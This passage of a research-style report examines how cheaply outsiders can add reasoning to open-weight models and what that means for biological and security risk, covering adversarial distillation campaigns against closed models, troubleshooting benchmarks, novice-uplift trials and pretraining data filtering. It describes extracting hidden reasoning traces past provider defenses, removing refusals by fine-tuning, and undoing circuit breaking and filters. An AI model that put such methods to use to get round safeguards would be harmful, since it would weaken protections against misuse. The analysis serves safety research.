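With open teachers, Griot and colleagues' students learned most from full traces and least from answers alone. OpenAI has since reported a comparison in an area closer to misuse. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, argues that exact traces need protection for computer security reasons. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive-security work, giving some a teacher's exact traces and others high-level summaries. After supervised fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning, the students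 given exact traces did better. O'Shei gives no scores, so his account shows the effect's direction but not its size. OpenAI has commercial as well as safety reasons to hide its traces, but independent teams found the same direction of effect in mathematics and medicine.

A summary of a reasoning trace still has some value for training a student model. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found that students trained on summaries from commercial models gained a nontrivial amount of skill, even when all the summaries were weighted equally. They also list other outputs that contain useful information, including answers, records of tool use, corrections of errors and feedback on proposed solutions, all of which a customer may legitimately need.

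They describe the provider's problem as a trade-off. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the protected version that customers use. The provider can make its replies less useful for training only by changing them, and has to keep the average change below some limit $\varepsilon$:

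$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

This is the same measure of difference that a student model is trained to make small in full matching. Suppose the original model gives a full explanation 90% of the time and a bare answer 10% of the time. A protected version that gives each half the time differs from the original by 0.51. One that always gives the bare answer differs by 2.3, and its customers never get an explanation. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, both customers and anyone who wants to copy the model get the original.

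Protection can also add computing time. On a set of school-level word problems, Allouah and colleagues put the overhead of a leading method at about 2.9 times the teacher's normal running time, and that of their own method at 1.6 times.

O'Shei objects to hidden traces for other reasons. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and that the trace often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. A company that can't see the trace may notice a harmful action only after it happens.

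### The dispute over closed models

Distillation is an ordinary technique when the teacher model's owner agrees to it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The dispute is over training on another company's model without permission, which developers call adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that this often breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

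Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the campaigns targeted Claude's strongest skills, namely coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on technical records of the accounts and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

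OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt that began in early July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Johnson's outlet asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

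China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the broader American allegations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Its response doesn't address the account records that Anthropic cites.

The volume of copying also doesn't measure how much the copying helped. Anthropic argues that these laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on skills taken from American models. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that a developer may use another model's output at many stages, for example to write the first data for a small model that then processes other data. After several such stages, it is hard to tell how much the original teacher model contributed.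 Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to determine how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further. Outsiders can't determine this because the developers don't publish their training data.

Both American companies say their new protections work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers are collecting around 90 to 99% less data. When OpenAI tested attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its own models, 54.0% succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. Anthropic estimated how much data distillers were still getting in practice, which it can do only for activity it detects, while OpenAI measured its defenses against attacks it chose. Researchers dispute how well such protections work, and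 Allouah and colleagues conclude that strong distillation is still hard to stop.

### Large laboratories and small outsiders

The accused companies are very different from someone who adds a reasoning stage for a few hundred dollars. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 13,000 times the number of examples s1 trained on. A laboratory at that scale has its own base models, research staff and large clusters. It wants to compete with the best models across many skills, and it needs a teacher near the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much computing power the developer has for training. A small outsider is short of both.

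A small outsider usually has a narrower aim and can meet it with open models as teachers. The Anthropic and OpenAI reports are therefore weak evidence about how easily one person could improve an open base model. They also don't show that one person could copy a closed model, since the campaigns relied on thousands of accounts. The success of s1 is equally weak evidence about the laboratories, because a high score on three short-answer tests falls far short of matching a frontier model.

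The new protections probably also affect the two groups differently. If real-world attempts succeeded at the rates in OpenAI's tests, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 1,850 attempts on the older model and 500,000 on the newer one. A large campaign could make 500,000 attempts, at the risk of detection, but one person with a few accounts could not. That person would also have little reason to try when R1 and its successors are free.

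The large laboratories do matter to small outsiders in one way, because they produce the open teachers. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), which makes the GLM models, distilled the computer-security skills of leading American models. If so, an outsider who trains on a GLM model's traces may gain some of those skills without ever contacting the original provider. Effective protection of closed models might then also slow the open teachers and widen the gap between the two. The gap had not visibly widened by December 2026. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But Moonshot may have collected much of the later model's training data before the protections took effect, so it is too early to tell whether they will widen the gap.

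### Teachers that arrive after release

Even if closed models were perfectly protected, outsiders could still get reasoning traces from open models, which keep improving. If open models stay three to ten months behind closed ones, then within a year outsiders will be able to train a base model published today on traces from an open model as strong as today's best closed one. Protection would therefore delay them by roughly the length of the gap.

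When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, there was no open-weight reasoning model to supply traces. Six months later, DeepSeek released R1, along with a model it had made by training the smallest Llama 3.1 base model on R1's traces. That model scored 50.4% on AIME 2024. Meta's weights had not changed, and no test that Meta ran before release could have used R1's traces.

The supply has grown since. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo were also out by December 1. Someone who downloaded a base model in January 2026 could therefore choose among six major new open-weight models by the end of the year, and all six will remain available in 2027.

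The best reasoning stage that outsiders can add to fixed weights can't get worse over time, because old teachers and traces remain available. How much it will improve is less certain. Replacing s1's teacher made a large difference on only one test, and a small student may reach a limit after which a stronger teacher adds little. The supply of open teachers also depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. If they stopped publishing their best weights, open teachers would improve more slowly.

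## Does reasoning learned on mathematics help with troubleshooting?

Most of the reasoning traces that outsiders can download are solutions to mathematics problems. Someone who wanted to cause harm through biology or computer security would need help with troubleshooting, and there is little direct evidence on whether training on contest mathematics makes a model better at this.

### Diagnosing a failed loaf

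Suppose a baker's dough hasn't risen after two hours. Troubleshooting means finding out why and deciding what to change.

| Step | Mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Four things could have stopped it: old yeast, a cold kitchen, water hot enough to kill the yeast, or too much salt. | Facts |
| The same packet of yeast raised a loaf yesterday and the kitchen is warm, so the water or the salt is to blame. | Reasoning |
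| A small batch with cooler water and the same share of salt would tell the two apart. | Reasoning |
| The small batch rises, so the water was too hot. | Reasoning |
| Water at about 35 °C is safe for yeast. | Facts |

A baker who didn't know that hot water kills yeast could reason just as carefully and still blame the salt. A baker who knew all four causes but changed everything at once might get a good loaf without learning what had gone wrong.

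Troubleshooting overlaps with recall, planning and tacit knowledge. Recall is answering a question such as "At what temperature does yeast die?" Planning happens before anything has gone wrong, as when the baker writes out a recipe and a timetable. Tacit knowledge is what practitioners know but seldom write down, such as how well-kneaded dough feels. An experienced baker might press the dough with a thumb and know the answer without going through the list.

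Mathematics traces give a model practice at the reasoning steps in the table, such as listing possibilities, rejecting some and checking the result, but they contain almost nothing about yeast. The reasoning also differs because a contest problem includes everything needed to solve it, while the baker has to decide what to find out next, and each test uses flour and time. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models reason for longer brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, but that leading systems are still bad at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

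### How written tests measure troubleshooting

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes the July 2026 release, which has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

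This scoring makes guessing almost worthless, but it also magnifies differences in accuracy. Someone with an independent 77% chance of judging each statement correctly will get all six statements in a question right 21% of the time. At 90% per statement, the score is 53%. Experts and good open models score close to 21% and 53% respectively, so a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may be only moderately better at judging individual statements.

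*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the VCT and on three related tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Questions used | Expert reference | Best open model |
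|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1 | GLM-5.2, 56.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31 | Beam, 61 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33 | Kimi K3, 59.3 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14 | Kimi K3, 47.9 |

The last three expert figures slightly overstate the experts' performance, since SecureBio describes them as scores above the median or mean expert. Many of the experts answered only questions matched to their specialties.

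Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the VCT, the same as the older Kimi K2.6, although it scored highest on two of the other tests. A model that is stronger overall may therefore be no better at virology troubleshooting. But the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so Kimi K3's score may also understate its ability. Reflection ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, so the results can't show how much reasoning contributed.

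ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology tests. The model is given laboratory protocols that contain mistakes and has to work out what to correct. OpenAI gives an expert baseline of 54% and reported 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026. On the VCT, by contrast, much weaker models beat the experts. The comparison with experts evidently depends a great deal on how the test is scored and which experts took it.

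One weakness of ProtocolQA is that a model may have seen the original protocols in training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which reduces this problem by asking three questions about each of 52 unpublished protocols. Twelve experts with doctorates supplied the human baseline. Even a version of gpt-oss with extra training on finding errors in protocols did worse than the experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

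In all three tests, the question's author has already decided what information the model gets. Real troubleshooting also includes choosing the next experiment, which *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) tested separately. It gave AI agents the records available at 20 decision points in real laboratory projects and compared each agent's next step with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although with a one-sentence hint they could show that they had the relevant knowledge. The test is small, each agent ran only once per task, and the laboratory's decision may not always have been the only good one. Still, these are among the strongest reasoning models available, and they seem to have trouble choosing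 the next experiment, which mathematics problems don't require.

Other companies are also starting to test models on messier evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because the charts and images selected for papers may be less ambiguous than daily lab results. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a test of protocol troubleshooting drawn from thousands of real experiments by customers and partners of the software company Benchling.

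### From mathematics to science questions

LIMO gained 18.7 points on GPQA Diamond after training on mathematics problems alone, which is the strongest sign that reasoning carries over from mathematics. The model must have applied something it learned from mathematics to other subjects.

It is unclear how far this extends to biology. GPQA Diamond has 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and only 19 biology questions. A gain of 18.7 points is 37 more correct answers, and all of them could have come from physics and chemistry, where many questions require calculation. A rise in the overall score therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at multiple-choice biology, let alone at troubleshooting, such as working out why a cell culture died.

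Other comparisons of the same model with and without a reasoning stage show smaller gains. Fine-tuning added about 8 points for s1, whose training set covered several subjects. Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student became much better at coding but slightly worse on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge. This fits the bread example, since a reasoning stage should help most when the model already has the facts and the hard part is combining them.

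Troubleshooting questions probably fall somewhere between mathematics and MMLU. They require a specialist's facts, but a model that has those facts can still go wrong by settling on the first plausible cause. A reasoning stage might help a good deal with that kind of failure. How much it improves troubleshooting overall depends on how often a given base model fails that way rather than for lack of facts, which mathematics scores don't measure.

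### A security model with an added reasoning stage

The closest available case in a hazard-related field is Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which a group at the network company Cisco released in January 2026 and described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Cisco had earlier continued the pretraining of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 8 billion tokens of security text. The group made an instruct model and, separately, the reasoning model from the resulting model.

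The reasoning stage had two parts. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples produced with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems. The second part was reinforcement learning on checkable answers in security, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives percentages for the instruct model and for the reasoning model after each part.

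| Test | Instruct | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of security threats | 65.0 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Classifying known vulnerabilities | 70.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Classifying recent vulnerabilities | 61.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| Identifying attack techniques | 35.8 | 39.4 | 49.1 |
| Multi-step security reasoning | 36.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
| SecBench, general security knowledge | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
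| GPQA, science | 31.9 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 43.6 | 33.1 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 82.3 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, combining facts from documents | 45.4 | 24.4 | 60.5 |
| HotpotQA, combining facts from documents | 58.4 | 9.6 | 54.8 |

The reasoning model beat the instruct model on eight of ten security tests. The gains were largest in classifying vulnerabilities and identifying attack techniques, both of which the training data covered. The 13-point gain in identifying attack techniques comes from only 60 test items. On four tests of broad security knowledge, the two models scored within 2 points of each other. On the multi-step test, which is the closest of the ten to troubleshooting, the reasoning model gained 4.7 points, but with 200 questions that could be chance, and reinforcement learning lowered the score.

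These results don't show that mathematics helped with security, because the group trained and tested on security and did not try a version without the security examples. It also used two million examples, 2,000 times as many as s1, so this isn't a cheap reasoning stage in the same sense.

During training, the model learned to skip its reasoning, writing for instance only "No" before a correct answer. Yang and colleagues had to penalize empty reasoning to stop this. This raises further doubt about how much these tests depend on reasoning. If a model can often answer a test's questions correctly without working anything out, the test is a poor measure of troubleshooting.

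General ability changed little overall. Yang and colleagues state that the reasoning model matches or beats the instruct model on eight of ten general tests, but in their results it scores higher on four and lower on six. Most of the differences are small, so "matches" is defensible in several cases. The large exceptions are 2WikiMultihopQA and a test of which replies people prefer, where the score nearly doubled, from 33.1% to 62.6%. Halfway through training, the HotpotQA score had fallen to 9.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's failure to follow instructions, since the score recovered after reinforcement learning that did not target the test. An evaluator who tested the model then would have badly underestimated it.

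The mathematics score is harder to explain. DeepSeek's distilled model, built on the same Llama base model but without Cisco's security text, scored 89.1% on MATH500, while Cisco's model scored 43.3% on MATH. Either Cisco's reasoning stage taught much less mathematics, or the test settings lowered its score by many points. Either way, the result of one outsider's reasoning stage is a poor guide to what another outsider could achieve with the same base model.

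The stage also affected refusals. The reasoning model handled 54% of a set of harmful requests safely without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and 93% with one. The instruct model handled 95% safely with its own system prompt. Someone who downloads the weights can choose whether to include the prompt.

### Novices with AI on written tests

Even if a reasoning stage improves a model's troubleshooting, the person using the model may not troubleshoot any better. Zhang and colleagues studied whether access to AI models helps people answer written questions. Over two months, ten people without a scientific background answered questions from the VCT and similar tests, sometimes with access to mid-2025 models and sometimes with only the internet.

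On the VCT they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts. Across the whole study, which also included 47 people who did coding tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

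The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability, even though they had plenty of time, several models to compare and no equipment to handle. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That strategy works when the model is usually right, but a novice has no independent way to tell when it is wrong.

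### Novices with AI at the bench

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The team chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the VCT.

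The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a standard laboratory virus. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
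| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was well within chance. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a moderate benefit is quite possible, but so is no benefit.

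Forecasters had expected more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast for the core tasks was 27% with AI and 12% without.

These models did well on written tests. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't carry over to lab work. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or recognize a wrong answer. The novices may also have used the models poorly. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded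 an image, although judging the health of cells is largely visual. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that demonstrations teach manual skills better than text does.

Missing hand skills explain only part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks in November 2026 for SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They examined a step in the cloning task where participants had to choose the right materials, which takes analysis but no manual work. The original coding counted 56 people as choosing correctly, 12 of whom completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore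 be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, which seems likely, at least for steps that depend on analysis. But a reasoning stage alone might not have corrected the advice, because the models that gave it included leading reasoning models of the time.

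The trial has limited relevance to people with some training, who can spot bad advice and ask better questions. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The missing comparison

Testing one base model on the VCT, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench before and after a cheap stage of reasoning training would help show how much that stage adds to hazard. The projects behind s1, Sky-T1, LIMO and OpenThinker3 published detailed scores in mathematics, coding or science, but these don't measure troubleshooting. The results for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning are closer to what is needed because they cover security, but they don't cover laboratory work.

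A good comparison would need at least four versions of the model: the base model with a few solved examples in the prompt, an instruct version, a version trained on mathematics traces alone, and a version trained on the same number of biology traces. The instruct version would show how much of the gain comes from following the question format. Comparing the two reasoning versions would show whether the subject of the traces matters.

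The computing would cost only about 170 dollars at the Tinker prices given earlier, assuming four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model each attempt the 107 text-only VCT questions ten times and use about 7,000 tokens per answer. Access to the questions is probably a bigger obstacle, since the people who hold them have good reason to keep them out of training data. The small number of questions is also an obstacle, because if two models each answer them once and score around 40%, a difference of less than about 13 points could be chance. Repeated attempts and question-by-question comparison would narrow that margin, but a gain of 2 or 3 points would still be hard to detect.

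Testing whether the gain helps a novice at the bench would cost far more. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT. The trial was still too small, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With the same low completion rate, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many. A trial comparing a base model with its cheaply trained reasoning version would probably need even more people, since the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

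## What a reasoning stage cannot supply

A reasoning stage can help a model work out why a baker's loaf didn't rise only if the model already knows that hot water kills yeast. Most facts in a field like biology come from observation, and a model that has never read about them can't deduce them.

Reasoning can sometimes fill a gap in a model's knowledge. A model that knows yeast is alive and that heat destroys proteins could guess that boiling water is bad for dough, even if it couldn't name the temperature at which the yeast starts to die. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training text. They consider it an open question whether dangerous skills can emerge this way from text that passed a safety filter. The limit is therefore firm for details such as measured values, but weaker for anything that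 follows from general principles.

### Missing and unexpressed knowledge

A model can fail a factual question because it was trained to refuse, because it seldom produces an answer that is stored in its weights, or because the answer isn't stored there. The score may be equally low in each case, but the remedies differ. Outsiders can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions. A reasoning stage may turn an answer that the model gives once in fifty attempts into its usual one, but if the fact is missing, only new information will help.

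In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues provide the best evidence on missing knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using ordinary text for some and text filtered to remove material related to biological threats for others.

The filter used a list of technical terms that a larger model had extracted from papers on the subject. A program searched every document for these terms, and about 92% passed. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, including much harmless biology. A gentler version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about 8,500 dollars at the November 2026 rental price.

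The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50%, so the full test could hardly distinguish knowledge from good guessing. The team therefore used two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, without ever showing it the options together.

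On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but still showed some ability, which may have come from test-taking habits. On the second, they scored at about chance. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

They also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, this worked about as well as filtering. The team then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The hazardous knowledge quickly returned in the circuit-broken models, although the new text wasn't about biological threats, so circuit breaking had evidently only hidden it. The filtered models had never learned the hazardous knowledge, and their scores did not change.

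Fine-tuning on relevant text was more effective, but still slow. The team trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models' scores rose, but O'Brien (2026), in posts on the forum LessWrong, describes them as still well below the unfiltered model's. The models were small and had modest abilities, and a better attack might have recovered more.

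The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was placed before each question. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

Another objection, from a commenter on O'Brien's posts, is that a clever enough model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general physics and chemistry. A 6.9-billion-parameter model with no reasoning stage is a poor test of this. The objection matters more for large reasoning models, although even they would need a source for measured values.

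### Why halving the biology text did so little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The company reused an existing filter for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets to about half their normal share of the pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. o4-mini is an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

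The amount removed probably explains much of the difference. If a fact appears in five documents, removing half of all documents at random has a 3% chance ($0.5^5$) of removing all five. A filter that catches 95% of documents containing the fact has a 77% chance ($0.95^5$). Randomly halving a dataset makes most facts less frequent but doesn't eliminate them, so a model may still learn them from the remaining mentions.

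The two teams also treated related text differently. O'Brien and colleagues searched the entire pretraining collection and accepted losing harmless documents that used the same terms. OpenAI removed half of particular datasets, leaving the other half and any related text elsewhere that passed its hazard filter. Casper and colleagues point out that developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered, which makes closer comparison difficult.

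Model size may also matter, though it isn't clear in which direction. A larger model such as gpt-oss-120b might learn a fact from fewer mentions, so the filter would have to be stricter. But a larger model would also have learned more from the filtered text, so removing that text has a larger effect.

*Deep Ignorance* also provides stronger evidence, because it compared models that differed only in their training text. By contrast, gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models with similar general scores, so a small effect could be hard to see when comparing them. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text. That seems reasonable for a model that already knows the field, but it doesn't apply to one that has never learned it.

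*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. The models kept their useful abilities, but their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by only 33%, so a filter can leave a model with partial knowledge.

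### Filtering results from 2026

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This reduced ability on viral proteins more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger. Performance on other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost ability, and cost no more than about 80 dollars even for the largest model.

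Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about 50 dollars, and they treat that run as enough to undo the filter. According to O'Brien, it wasn't enough, because the fine-tuned models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues are right that computing is a minor expense here, but their estimate assumes, as they acknowledge, that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

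Researchers are also looking for ways to make filtering harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further and train the model to be bad at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that lowered the probability the model gave to some of those documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning here means suppressing the subject in a filtered model after pretraining.

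| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement twentyfold. The requirement is still tiny, since training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one H100. The advantage grew with model size, but the trend may not continue to models a hundred times larger.

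About 100,000 tokens of training were enough to undo document filtering alone, roughly as much text as 19 of DeepSeek's training examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens were not enough. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer specific questions. The unfiltered 1-billion-parameter model was also easy to match, because a model that small knows little medicine. Evaluators who want to know how much training a filter can withstand should therefore measure recovery on question answering as well as text prediction.

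### How facts get in after release

A short reasoning stage on mathematics teaches a model very few facts about biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models learned nothing measurable about biological threats even from much longer training on encyclopedia articles.

Testing the base model's factual knowledge therefore remains informative if outsiders add only this cheap, general stage. Scores on multiple-choice questions may still rise somewhat, because a reasoning model is better at eliminating wrong options. Questions without listed options avoid much of this problem. A more direct check would be to give the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* the same reasoning stage and compare them again. Both are public, so this would need no new pretraining.

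The argument fails if the outsider trains on traces from the field itself. A teacher model's solution to a biology problem includes the facts it uses, and the student model learns them along with the reasoning. A thousand traces can cover only a small part of a field, but a narrow task may not need much more. With hundreds of thousands of traces, it becomes hard to distinguish teaching a model to reason from teaching it a subject.

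Continued pretraining can add far more knowledge than a reasoning stage can. At Tinker's price for a 9-billion-parameter model, training on as much text as Cisco used for its security model would cost about $11,700. That is well above what s1's final run cost, but a small company could afford it.

Good data may be harder to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This is a real obstacle for an attacker without expertise, but a smaller one if an open-weight teacher model already contains the relevant knowledge, because the model can generate some of the training text.

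Search may require no training at all. For its biology tests, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved the results. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that search gave an attacker limited extra help, since a person could look up the same documents. O'Brien has since changed his mind, writing that he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model that can reason about what it finds reads the documents and also does part of the work that follows.

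He now thinks his paper made filtering look too promising, and that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. A robust defense would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He thinks this will take new science rather than more of the existing techniques.

### Matching the test to the model

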